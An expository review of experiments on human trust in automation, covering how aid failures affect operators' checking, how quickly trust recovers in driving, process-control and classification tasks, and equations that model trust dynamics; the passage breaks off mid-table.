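The early failure seems to have protected students well against errors half an hour later. After two hours, the groups differed by one student. The protection may have faded, or the gap may have shrunk by chance. The experiment is only weak evidence that an early failure still prevents errors after two hours, even though the students were still checking more.

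### Operators who looked but did not see

Operators can keep checking after it has stopped being useful. In Manzey and colleagues' other experiment, 42 students worked with one of three aids, and another 14 diagnosed every fault without one. One aid only gave a diagnosis, another also listed what to do, and the most automated one also carried out the actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis. Each aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Between 36% and 50% of the students in each aided group followed the wrong diagnosis, 18 people in all. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

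Eleven of the 18 had opened every necessary reading. Manzey and colleagues found that students who caught the aid's error spent longer on each reading they opened when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who followed the aid spent as long on each one as they had when it was right. The two groups' viewing times had not differed before the failure, so they could not have been used to predict who would miss the error.

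In the experiment with 88 students, three of the four who had opened every necessary reading without taking it in said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right. It was actually much lower. Among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

Reichenbach and colleagues infer that these students kept up their routine of opening readings but stopped paying attention to them. The students may instead have seen the low flow and misremembered it to fit the decision they had just made, but the viewing times make this less likely, because someone who notices a contradiction would usually pause over it.

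A steady verification score therefore doesn't prove steady caution. In Manzey and colleagues' other experiment, students with an aid took 93.5% of the necessary steps. In the larger experiment, with 88 students, those who had two hours with the aid and no early failure took 92.0%. Yet 43% of the aided students in the other experiment followed the first wrong diagnosis, compared with 20% of the students in the larger one who had not met a failure before. The wrong diagnoses may not have been equally hard to spot, but the score clearly misses something important.

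Decision times are also uninformative. They did not differ significantly between students with and without an early failure. Students with a similarly automated aid took about 21 seconds per fault, so opening 6% more readings would add only about a second. That difference would be hard to detect, and it would not show whether students were reading more carefully.

### Do correct diagnoses wear caution down?

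Reichenbach and colleagues propose two feedback loops. In the positive loop, correct advice raises trust, so the operator checks less. Because the aid is usually right, nothing bad happens, which rewards the operator for checking less. If this repeats often enough, the operator could end up hardly checking at all. In the negative loop, a failure lowers trust and makes the operator check more. Reichenbach and colleagues expected a failure to have a much stronger effect than a correct diagnosis.

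On this account, the negative loop starts an operator's caution after a failure, and the positive loop ends it. How long the caution lasts would depend mainly on how quickly correct diagnoses make the operator check less.

The evidence for the negative loop is fairly good, because students who had experienced a failure trusted the aid less and checked it more. The evidence for the positive loop is much weaker. Trust rose as the aid kept being right, but students who had not experienced an early failure did not measurably reduce their checking over two hours. They were also no more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones (three students did) than after five (six did), although a split at least this uneven would occur by chance nearly half the time.

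In Manzey and colleagues' other experiment, the one decline was that students opened fewer of the useful but nonessential readings as the session went on. They kept opening most of the necessary ones. Manzey and colleagues interpret this as students learning to check efficiently. It would be wrong to call this complacency, because the students skipped the readings they needed least.

Effort seems to affect checking more than time does, at least in a session of this length. Students took 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults but 91.1% for the most complex. Most of those who skipped steps on complex faults had the most automated aid, and they usually opened the readings but skipped the control actions. Since their aid carried out all the repairs, they may have come to see acting as the aid's job.

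Two hours may be too short for the positive loop to reduce checking. Students who know they are in an experiment may also keep checking every diagnosis, as instructed, for longer than an employee would. An operator who has checked an aid every day for a year without finding a mistake has much more reason to stop.

### Caution about one kind of failure

Bahner and colleagues showed in an experiment with missed alarms that caution can be narrow. One group of about a dozen students received only a warning that the aid could fail. For the other group, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenters told the students afterwards how many faults they had detected.

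All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly. In the two minutes before each of these nine faults, when the aid was reporting no problem, students who had experienced missed alarms opened about 19 readings per minute, compared with 14 for the others. They continued checking at this higher rate for roughly an hour.

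The aid then missed the tenth fault. Of the students who had only received a warning, 80% failed to notice the fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. When the aid missed the thirteenth fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The students who had only received a warning seem to have learned about as much from one missed alarm during the test as the others had from two in training.

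At the next fault, the alarm worked but the diagnosis was wrong. The aid had missed two of the previous four faults, and about four in five students had noticed the most recent miss. Even so, 74% followed the wrong diagnosis, and missed alarms in training made no difference. The experiment was so small that a moderate benefit could have gone undetected, but with so many students making the error, the missed alarms can't have offered much protection. In this case, there was effectively no period of caution about diagnoses after the aid failed.

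Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked earlier ones more thoroughly. They had opened 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49% for students who followed the wrong diagnosis. About a fifth of those who followed it did so despite having checked everything.

Bahner and colleagues describe the reverse case, an earlier experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Students who had experienced these failures checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21% of the participants in that experiment still followed a wrong diagnosis at the end.

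Bahner and colleagues consider it desirable for operators to judge each function separately, because the reliability of an alarm may be a poor guide to the reliability of a diagnosis. This is reasonable when the two functions fail for unrelated reasons. But if one faulty sensor feeds both, a missed alarm is a good reason to doubt the next diagnosis, and judging the two separately would mislead the students.

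Operators therefore need to experience every important type of failure in training. They may need the most practice with wrong advice. Also using a simulated process-control task, Wickens and colleagues found that an aid's first failure reduced accuracy much more when the aid gave wrong advice than when it gave none.

### Operators who met many failures without becoming cautious

An AutoCAMS operator who accepts a wrong diagnosis soon finds out, because the alarm stays red. If nothing shows that the automation has failed, an operator can experience dozens of failures and learn very little from them. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults track a target with a joystick and manage an aircraft's fuel while automation monitored four gauges. In each 10-minute block, 16 faults moved a pointer away from its normal position. A red light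 came on when the automation detected a fault. If it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the fault disappeared after 10 seconds unless the participant corrected it sooner.

For half the participants, the automation caught the same number of the 16 faults in every block, either 14 or 9. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every 10 minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues expected constant reliability to encourage participants to form an early idea of what the automation could do and rarely reconsider it.

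All participants started at a similar level. From the second block onwards, those whose automation varied in reliability caught significantly more of the faults it missed. Their detection rate exceeded 80% after the fourth block, while the rate stayed low for participants whose automation had constant reliability. Whether the constant automation caught 14 faults or 9 made no significant difference. Participants with the less reliable version encountered 70 failures in the first 100 minutes and still did not become good at catching them.

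This seems to contradict the Berlin results, in which one failure raised checking for two hours. The difference is probably due to feedback. A participant who overlooked a fault on the gauges saw a green light and, 10 seconds later, a normal pointer. Participants may not have noticed most of the 70 failures, and failures they didn't notice could not make them more cautious. Changing reliability may help by keeping operators from settling into a fixed rate of checking, although the experiment did not test this directly.

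Workload also matters. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported that when monitoring was participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. A failure might therefore produce lasting caution in a quiet control room but not in a busy one.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues also simulated a catastrophic failure by switching the automation off for the last 20 minutes. In the original report, participants with constant reliability improved after the automation stopped working, but did not catch up with those with variable reliability within the 20 minutes. The improvement weakens the case that reliance on automation persists even after a total failure.

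It is also unclear how many participants realised that the automation had stopped. The most obvious sign was that the red light no longer came on, which someone busy with a joystick could easily overlook. Even those who realised would have had less practice at spotting an abnormal pointer, because they had caught fewer of them earlier. The remaining gap could therefore reflect ignorance of the failure or lack of practice as well as continued reliance, so it does not show that operators keep relying on automation they know has failed.

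### From two hours to one week

The longest follow-up within a single session in these experiments is two hours, between the early and final failures in Reichenbach and colleagues' study. The longest overall is one week, in another process-control experiment with 45 participants. They trained for three and a half hours with automation that either was fully reliable, misdiagnosed faults, or missed them. A week later, they spent three hours with automation that both misdiagnosed and missed faults.

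Participants who had trained with missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Operators can therefore be careful about one type of failure but not another even after the day of training. Across the experiment, wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did.

The types of training had produced different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test. A few hours of new experience with the automation apparently overrode what participants had learned a week before. This suggests that experience matters more than the passage of time, but doesn't prove it, because no group took the test immediately after training. The automation also failed during the test, so the result doesn't show how quickly trust would have converged if the automation had worked perfectly.

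A week is still short compared with the time between failures in many workplaces. Only the autopilot studies by Beringer and Harris tested a longer interval, and pilots who returned after nine months did no better than newcomers. Those pilots had to disconnect a faulty autopilot rather than check an aid's diagnoses, so we can't use their result to infer how process operators would behave between one week and nine months after a failure. To find out, researchers could bring different groups of AutoCAMS students back after one, three and nine months, and present each group with a wrong diagnosis as its first fault.

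## How quickly does trust return once the automation works again?

In one driving simulator, drivers regained their trust in an automated car within about ten minutes of seeing it swerve twice into the next lane. In an online experiment, people's trust in a decision aid kept falling even as its reliability rose from 50%, no better than a coin toss, to 100%. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the drivers had seen the automation work before it failed, while the people online started with a useless aid and had to come to trust it for the first time.

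### Two swerves in a 15-minute drive

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tested 40 drivers who had little or no experience of automated driving. The simulated car steered and controlled its speed on a motorway, and drivers could watch YouTube videos on a tablet while remaining responsible for safety. Each driver completed three drives of about 15 minutes. In the third, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. The swerves came about two and four minutes into the drive for half the drivers, and about ten and twelve minutes in for the other half.

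The experimenters asked drivers eight times per drive to rate their trust in the system at that moment on a scale from 1 to 7. The questions came 10 and 90 seconds after each event. The failure reduced trust by an average of 31% in the early group and 35% in the late group. In the early group, trust was already rising 10 seconds after the second swerve ended, and it kept rising until the sixth rating. Ebinger and colleagues conclude that it recovered fully. About ten minutes of the drive remained after the second swerve, so recovery took no longer than that. The late group had less than three minutes left, which is too little time to show a full recovery.

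"Full recovery" here means a return to the level at the start of the drive. Trust usually grows while automation works, so drivers who never experienced a failure might have ended higher, but the third drive had no such group. Two earlier simulator experiments included a group without failures. In both experiments, the other drivers' automated car malfunctioned once, switched on its indicator, slowed down and stopped at the roadside. In the first experiment, these drivers' trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale and returned to 5.7 after the car's next overtaking manoeuvre. By the end of the drive, their trust did not differ significantly from that of drivers whose car had worked throughout.

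In the second of those experiments, some drivers learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces could interfere with the sensors, and practised the emergency stop. Their trust did not fall measurably after the malfunction. Knowing the cause may have made the malfunction less surprising, though only 12 drivers received this preparation and then experienced the malfunction. Drivers also have less reason to distrust a car that stops safely than one that leaves its lane.

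Ebinger and colleagues regard the quick changes in trust as a sign that drivers calibrate it well. That is too generous if the driver has no reason to think anyone has fixed the fault. A short run without trouble, like the waterworks operator's 12 correct diagnoses, is weak evidence that the fault is gone. A driver who started out sceptical could return to their initial level of trust without overtrusting the car, but one who started out confident, and is just as confident ten minutes after the second swerve, has probably regained trust too quickly.

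### An aid that became perfect

Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), asked people online whether a picture made of blue and orange squares contained more blue or more orange. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49. An automated aid recommended an answer. Over six blocks of 50 pictures, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for 53 participants and fell from 100% to 50% for 45 others. Participants rated their trust in the aid every ten pictures. They never learned whether their own answers or the aid's were correct.

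Trust fell in both groups. In a second experiment, 49 people used an aid that started at 70% reliability and reached 100% in the fourth block. Their trust rose until the fourth block, then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to regain after people have used a very unreliable system, and that people should start using automation only when it is reliable enough.

The Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, where the research took place, offers an explanation in a blog post. People who start with a very poor aid may quickly learn to disregard it. They then stop checking how well it is doing, so they never find out that it has improved.

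Two findings don't fit this explanation well. During the first block, people with the 50% aid trusted it more than people with the 70% aid trusted theirs, so the worse aid did not make a worse first impression. People whose aid improved also gave more correct answers as it improved, which means they were still using its advice. The 50% and 70% groups were in separate experiments, and participants were not randomly assigned between them, so some other difference between the groups may have contributed to the result.

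Trust did not keep falling in a very similar experiment. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave 80 participants the same task but asked them to answer both before and after seeing the aid's recommendation. Trust stayed flat whether the aid was getting better or worse. The finding that trust failed to rise with reliability is therefore more robust than the finding that it kept falling.

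In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) then told another 80 participants the right answer after every picture. If people had failed to trust the improved aid only because they couldn't see the improvement, this feedback should have raised their trust. But trust again stayed flat in both groups, even though an attentive participant would have seen the aid make about 25 errors in the first block and none in the last.

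Participants who started with the perfect aid trusted it more throughout, even after its reliability had fallen to 50%. This suggests that a first impression can last for 300 decisions. However, the published test of this difference has 452 degrees of freedom for only 80 people, so the analysis seems to have treated repeated measurements of the same person as independent. That would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

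### Regaining trust and earning it for the first time

The drivers saw two failures after a good record. Participants with the improving aid saw up to 75 wrong recommendations in the first 250, before it became perfect, and had not seen it perform well before that. Even the aid that started at 70% made only about 30 errors before it became perfect. The results are compatible if trust returns easily after a brief lapse but grows slowly, or not at all, after a long run of errors from the start. No experiment has tested this by giving people the same task and varying only the length of the bad period.

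Another possible reason is that the drivers could see for themselves when the car was back in its lane. With a 51:49 picture, it is hard to tell good advice from bad. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study whose participants were mostly nurses, people gave wrong AI recommendations much lower trust ratings than correct ones, before anyone told them which were wrong. Over 21 cases, their trust declined in one series and stayed fairly stable in the other. How trust changes can therefore depend on which cases people see, as well as on how often the AI is right.

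It is harder to explain why trust stayed flat among people who received feedback, because feedback did affect trust in another experiment. In *User Trust Dynamics* (2017), Yu, Conway and colleagues asked 21 people to check the quality of drinking glasses in a simulated factory. A lamp lit up when an automated monitor classified a glass as faulty. Participants, who could not inspect the glass themselves, decided whether to pass it, then saw its true condition and rated their trust in the monitor. Each participant used four monitors, with reliabilities of 100%, 90%, 80% and 70%, for 30 glasses each. By the end, average trust in the four monitors matched their reliabilities almost perfectly.

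These participants only had to judge the monitor, whereas people in the colour task also had to form and defend an opinion. The experimenters also told the factory participants that each block used a new monitor. Average trust in the 90%, 80% and 70% monitors started at about the same level, so people seem to have judged each one afresh. Ebinger and colleagues likewise told drivers that each drive used a different version of the automation. In the colour task, the aid stayed the same and only the fictional place where it tested soil changed.

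In a workplace, operators may stop judging an aid by its past errors if they hear that technicians have replaced it, but may keep doing so if it improves through unannounced software updates. A simple test would be to tell half the participants in the colour task that they had received a new aid.

Researchers could isolate the effect of a bad history by adapting a design from *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* In that study, people classified vessels with an aid that was 90% reliable for one group and 60% reliable for another. After 40 decisions, both aids changed to 75% without notice, so any lasting difference between the groups has to come from their earlier experience. Changing both aids to 100% instead would show how much longer trust takes to grow after a bad start.

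### How many successes make up for one failure?

In the glass factory, failures affected trust more than successes did. On a scale from 0 (a participant's lowest rating) to 1 (their highest), one failure lowered trust by 0.17, two in a row by 0.32 and three in a row by 0.58. Four successes in a row raised it by 0.20, slightly more than one failure lowered it, and a fifth added almost nothing.

Reichenbach and colleagues' figure of about 20 correct diagnoses to offset a wrong one is hard to compare with this. Their students rated their trust much less often, and a wrong diagnosis gave them extra work, while a wrong decision about a glass cost only $100 of imaginary money. There is no reason to expect the same number of successes to offset a failure in both studies.

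How quickly trust returns should also depend on what people believe caused the failure, not just on how many successes follow it. If a driver thinks glare made the car swerve, an hour of driving at night should do little to restore trust in the car on a sunny day, while ten minutes in bright sunshine might do much more.

### Lower trust with no time to recover

Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, found a large drop in trust after a session of failures in a driving simulator. The analysis covers 50 participants who each completed four drives of about five minutes. In every drive, the automated car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely, and the driver was supposed to take over by braking or steering. The screen displayed a message to brake in two of the drives and gave no warning in the other two.

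The share of participants who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% before the session to 28% afterwards. The share who thought automated driving was safer than manual driving fell from 58% to 24%. Participants also rated their trust during the session, and the average was 4.7 out of 7 after failures with a warning and 3.9 after failures without one.

The study did not test whether trust recovers, because participants had no failure-free drive between the last failure and the final questionnaire. They also answered the first questionnaire before they had tried the simulator, and no comparison group drove a working car. The effect of the failures therefore can't be separated from the effect of the simulator itself, which may have seemed less impressive than people's idea of a self-driving car.

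The questionnaire covered automated vehicles in general, so a few bad drives in one simulated car seem to have affected people's opinion of the whole technology. A driver might come to trust a repaired car again but still hesitate to buy another automated one, and ratings of a single system would miss this.

### Early and late failures

Whether an early failure damages trust more than a late one depends partly on when researchers ask about trust. Ebinger and colleagues describe two robot experiments by Desai and colleagues that had opposite results. In the first (2012), people filled in a questionnaire after the run, and late failures seemed worse. In the second (2013), the researchers added up the changes in trust that people reported during the run, and early failures seemed worse.

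Both results could come from people who react the same way to early and late failures. Suppose an operator rates her trust once a minute for 15 minutes. Her rating starts at 6 out of 7, drops to 4 when the automation fails, and then rises by 0.25 a minute until it returns to 6.

| Measure | Failure just before the 3rd rating | Failure just before the 13th rating | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
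| Last rating | 6 | 4.5 | Late failures are worse |
| Sum of all 15 ratings | 81 | 84.75 | Early failures are worse |
| Drop from the rating before the failure to the one after | 2 | 2 | Timing makes no difference |

The last trust rating is lower after the late failure because the operator has had only two minutes to recover. The sum of the ratings is lower after the early failure because it includes the whole recovery, while most of the recovery from the late failure happens after the run ends. If the ratings continued for another ten minutes, both differences would disappear.

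Ebinger and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing the ratings just before and just after the failure. The similar drops of 31% and 35% suggest that timing doesn't have a large effect, but with 20 drivers in each group they don't rule out a moderate one. The data are compatible with an early failure reducing trust by 12 percentage points more than a late one, or by 19 points less. The comparison also depends on measuring the drop as a percentage. A fall from 5 to 3.5 and a fall from 6 to 4.2 are both 30%, but the second is larger in rating points. If trust grows during a drive, a late failure can therefore cause a larger drop in rating points even when the percentage drop is no larger.

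In the glass factory, each failure lowered trust less as people gained experience with a monitor. Yu and colleagues call this the inertia of trust. They too compared ratings before and after each failure, so the timing of the ratings can't explain the result. However, people with more experience of a monitor had usually seen it fail before, and someone who already knows that a monitor makes mistakes learns less from another. The drivers believed that they had a new version of the automation, and their first strong swerve was its first failure, whether it came after two minutes or ten. Later failures may lower trust less because people have seen earlier ones, rather than because time has passed.

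How severe a failure is can matter more than when it happens. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people a series of 14 images with an AI's classifications. Participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. The AI made at most one mistake, always a false alarm about something harmless. Depending on the group, the mistake was serious or minor and came first, last or at a random point.

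Participants rated their trust once, after the last image, on a five-point scale. Trust averaged 3.11 when the mistake came first and 3.01 when it came last, so timing alone made little difference. When the mistake came last, trust averaged 2.72 if it was serious and 3.35 if it was minor. The significant differences between individual groups all involved a serious final mistake in the military role. One participant who saw the mistake first said that the AI had gone "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

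Freel and colleagues attribute the effect of late mistakes both to recency bias (the tendency to give recent events too much weight) and to the lack of time for trust to recover. Their design can't separate the two, because people who saw the mistake first had 13 correct classifications in which to regain trust, while people who saw it last had none. Showing everyone another 13 correct classifications before the rating would help separate them. If the extra damage from a late mistake disappeared, the people who saw it had just needed more time.

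The timing of an error may also affect how much people say they trust automation without affecting how much they rely on it. In an experiment described by the Berlin University Alliance (2025), people rated an AI as more trustworthy if its error came early than if it came late, but followed its advice to much the same extent. Some of them may not have noticed the errors. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) reports that the timing of an error no longer had a significant effect on reliance when users had more control over how they used an algorithm's predictions. How people use the advice matters more for automation bias than how they rate the AI, and it is also the outcome that Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) chose for their work on the timing of errors in *The Trust Recovery Journey*.

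### Trust and checking can separate

Drivers trusted the automation less and relied on it less when the road became more dangerous. In the second drive, Ebinger and colleagues added heavy rain, poor visibility and slight swerves, and told drivers that half their pay depended on how well they drove. Average trust fell to 3.8, from 5.7 in the easy first drive. Drivers took manual control 3.3 times on average, up from 1.3, and spent 27% of the time looking at the videos, down from 42%.

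Drivers watched the road more as soon as the car swerved strongly in the third drive. They soon went back to their videos, but their trust took longer to recover. In the spacecraft simulation, by contrast, participants kept up their extra checking after much of their trust had returned.

| Experiment | What happened to trust | What happened to behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Swerving car, Ebinger and colleagues | Fell by about a third, then recovered within about ten minutes | Drivers watched the road more, but stopped doing so before trust had fully recovered |
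| Spacecraft simulation, Reichenbach and colleagues | Fell, then partly recovered over two hours | Students checked slightly more throughout |
| Colour task, Holland and colleagues | Stayed flat | People followed a better aid more often |
| Glass factory, Yu and colleagues | Came to match each monitor's reliability | People tended to follow monitors they trusted more |

The contrast between the car and the spacecraft is less certain than it looks in the table. Ebinger and colleagues note that they can't tell from their data whether monitoring returned to normal faster than trust. They also compared the same drivers over time, while Reichenbach and colleagues compared students who had experienced an early failure with students who hadn't. The lasting difference in the spacecraft simulation was only about five percentage points. Judging by how much drivers varied between the first two drives,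 a sample of 19 drivers would usually be too small to detect a change of that size in how much they watched the road.

If the contrast is real, one plausible reason is that checking is a greater inconvenience for the driver than for the student. A driver who watches the road has to give up the video for as long as the caution lasts, while a student who opens one more reading loses a second or so. People may therefore keep up an easy precaution long after they have stopped feeling suspicious, and drop an inconvenient one while they still have doubts.

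The instructions also differed. The spacecraft experimenters told students always to cross-check the aid, but Ebinger and colleagues told drivers that they could do other things while the car drove. Students who kept checking may simply have been following instructions, and the early failure may have reminded them why they had been told to check.

The kind of failure could matter as well. A driver may notice a strong swerve even while watching a video, but a student can't tell a wrong diagnosis from a right one without opening the readings. A driver and a student who are equally suspicious could therefore have good reason to behave differently, because only the driver can wait for the automation to do something odd.

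Nobody has tested these explanations against one another. Researchers could start by making each reading in the spacecraft simulation take ten seconds to open for half the students. If the time checking takes is the main explanation, the extra checking after a failure should fade much sooner in that half. To test whether the instructions matter, they could tell some students to check only when they thought it necessary.

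### Can behaviour reveal trust?

Yu and colleagues suggest that a system could estimate its user's trust from how often the user follows its advice. As people used the 70% monitor, their trust and reliance both declined, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.67 for the 80% monitor and close to zero for the 90% monitor. From about the nineteenth glass onwards, it was at least 0.76 for all three.

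These figures are much weaker evidence than they look. The researchers averaged the data over all participants and over ten glasses at a time, so each point on the curve shares nine of its ten glasses with the next. Two smoothed curves that both drift downwards will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. The later period contains only seven such points. A correlation between group averages also can't show that an individual who trusts the monitor less will follow it less.

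The colour task gives a direct reason for doubt, because people's behaviour changed while their trust did not. Holland and colleagues recorded how often people switched to the aid's answer when it disagreed with their own. Switching tended to increase as the aid improved and decrease as it got worse. The two trends differed significantly, though neither was significant alone. Holland and colleagues conclude that people's dependence on a system can change independently of their trust in it.

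But switching can rise with reliability even if people don't notice that the aid has improved. Suppose someone's first answer is right 70% of the time. When the aid disagrees, she switches 50% of the time if she was wrong, because she tends to feel unsure then, and 30% of the time if she was right. These two rates stay the same however reliable the aid is. With a 50% reliable aid, she was right in most of the disagreements, and she switches in 36% of them. With a perfect aid, she was wrong in every disagreement, so she switches in 50%.

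Someone who switches to the aid's answer whenever she is unsure will give better final answers once the aid improves, even if her habit stays the same. People in the colour task may therefore have been responding to their own uncertainty rather than to the aid's record. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often people switched early and late in the session, using pictures that left them equally unsure. If people switched no more often once the aid had become perfect, they had not learned to rely on it more.

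## Which equations describe the loss and return of trust?

Several equations predict a person's trust in automation, updating the estimate after every trial or every second. Most predict that trust returns soon after a single failure, but their predictions differ for automation with a long record of failures. With comparable settings, one equation predicts that trust recovers after at most 16 successes, while another predicts that it takes more than 1,000.

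### Lee and Moray's equation

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, fitted an early equation of this kind to ratings from people running a simulated pasteurisation plant. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe the experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater, each by hand or automatically, for 60 trials over three days, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. A pump stopped responding accurately on trial 26 and again on trial 40. According to Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, the fault lasted for one trial on one day and for every trial on another.

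Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, restate the equation, which is, with its products multiplied out:

Trust(t) = 0.570 Trust(t−1) − 0.740 Fault(t) + 0.296 Fault(t−1) + 0.062 Performance(t) − 0.013 Performance(t−1)

Here t is the current trial and t−1 the one before. Performance runs from 0 to 100%. Fault is 0 when the pump works and otherwise ranges from 1, for a pump error of about 15%, to 4, for an error of about 35%.

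The table shows what the equation implies about lag. Each column follows one disturbance that lasts a single trial, with everything else constant.

| Trials since the disturbance | Trust lost after a fault of size 4 | Trust lost after a 10-point fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.96 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

The fault lowers trust by about three points, and five sixths of that loss is recovered by the next trial. The remaining loss then shrinks by 43% per trial, halving about every 1.2 trials. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, therefore describes the effects of faults as spread over several trials.

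If the same fault continues, the loss grows from 3.0 points to 4.1 and then levels off. When the fault ends, the loss falls to 1.2 points on the next trial and to 0.2 on the fourth. Trust therefore takes only about one trial longer to recover from a whole day of faults than from a single fault, which seems too small a difference.

Raeth and Reising report that Lee and Moray added data from two or three trials back without improving the fit. The previous trust rating already partly reflects every earlier fault, so this result does not show that operators remember only one trial. In an experiment by Dekarske and colleagues, 80 people counted targets on a screen with the help of software agents of varying ability. When the researchers tested models across two groups of participants, a time-series model predicted the next trust rating moderately better than a regression that ignored earlier trials.

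The equation puts no upper limit on trust. If performance stays at 100% and nothing fails, it predicts a trust rating of 11.4 on a scale that ends at 10. It may describe the middle of the scale well, but it can't be right for operators who already trust the automation almost completely, and they are most at risk of automation bias.

### A simple learning rule

A learning rule can keep trust between 0 and 1 by making each change depend on how much room is left. Suppose a success closes 10% of the gap between present trust and full trust, while a failure removes 40% of present trust:

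After a success: new trust = T + 0.1 × (1 − T)

After a failure: new trust = 0.6 × T

An operator's trust falls from 0.80 to 0.48 after one failure. The gap to full trust is then 0.52, and each success multiplies it by 0.9, so after n successes it is 0.52 × 0.9ⁿ. Trust is back at 0.80 when the gap is 0.20. Solving 0.52 × 0.9ⁿ = 0.20 gives n = ln(0.20/0.52) / ln(0.9), or about nine successes.

The half-life of the gap is the number of successes that halves it. Solving 0.9ⁿ = 0.5 gives n = ln(0.5) / ln(0.9), or about 6.6 successes. It is the same whether trust starts at 0.48 or at 0.10. If each success closed only 5% of the gap, the half-life would be 13.5 successes, and trust would take about 19 successes to return to 0.80. That is close to the 20 correct diagnoses that Reichenbach and colleagues estimated for their spacecraft simulation.

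The unequal rates make trust quick to lose and slow to regain. At a trust of 0.80, a failure removes 0.32, which is 16 times the 0.02 that a success adds. But part of this imbalance comes from the high starting point. If both rates were 10%, a failure at 0.80 would still remove 0.08, four times what a success adds. At a trust of 0.20, a failure removes 0.08 and a success adds the same amount, even with the original rates. An experiment in which trust falls faster than it rises therefore doesn't prove that people learn more from failures, especially if they trusted the automation highly to begin with.

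### How much trust does a failure cost?

Real failures do not all lower trust by the same amount. Yang and colleagues showed 75 participants 150 pictures and then tested their memory over 40 trials. On each trial, a participant chose which of two pictures had appeared before, saw an automated aid's recommendation and then made a final choice. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants learned whether their final choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

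| Participant's first choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |

Trust fell more after a wrong recommendation when the participant's final choice was also wrong (5.0 points against 3.7, p = 0.01). Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the aid made the same mistake in both cases. Among wrong final choices, trust also fell marginally more if the participant had been right without the aid (5.0 against 4.2, p = 0.07). The participant's unaided answer made a clearer difference after correct recommendations, which raised trust more when they led a participant to correct a mistake than when they confirmed a correct choice.

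The evidence for outcome bias could also be explained by higher trust before the failure. A participant who started with the right picture could end with the wrong one only by switching to the aid's answer, and people probably switched when they trusted the aid more. Under the learning rule, a failure reduces trust more when trust is higher. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing failures that followed the same trust rating, or by deciding the final outcome partly by chance.

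If outcome bias is real, operators should stay cautious longer after a failure that causes harm. An operator who loses 5.0 points of trust and regains 1.2 with each success needs about four successes to recover, compared with about three after losing 3.7. But whether a failure caused harm is a poor guide to how carefully she ought to check, since a near miss reveals the same fault in the aid as an accident.

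How much successes and failures change trust also depends on what people can learn from each. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged over 50 trials whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence. The AI was right half the time but, depending on the group, was overconfident or underconfident. Li and Steyvers fitted a rule in which trust changes in proportion to the difference between what happened and what the person expected. With the overconfident AI, the estimated learning rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after errors and 0.29 after correct answers. With the underconfident AI, it was 0.14 after errors and 0.51 after correct answers.

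When an AI understated its ability, people learned more from its successes, which counts against treating "failures matter more" as a fixed law. The model matched 75% of participants' judgements, but Li and Steyvers do not report testing it on data held out from the fitting.

### Trust that settles with experience

Under the learning rule, the thousandth failure hurts as much as the first if trust is at the same level. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, propose an equation in which experience makes trust more stable. They describe trust at each moment by a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1, and use its average as the forecast:

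Trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. For most participants, the estimated amount was larger for failures. As α and β grow, each new event changes the ratio less.

Suppose a success adds 1 to α and a failure adds 4 to β. The table compares a new user with an experienced one who has the same level of trust.

| | New user | Experienced user |
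|---|---|---|
| α and β before the failure | 8 and 2 | 80 and 20 |
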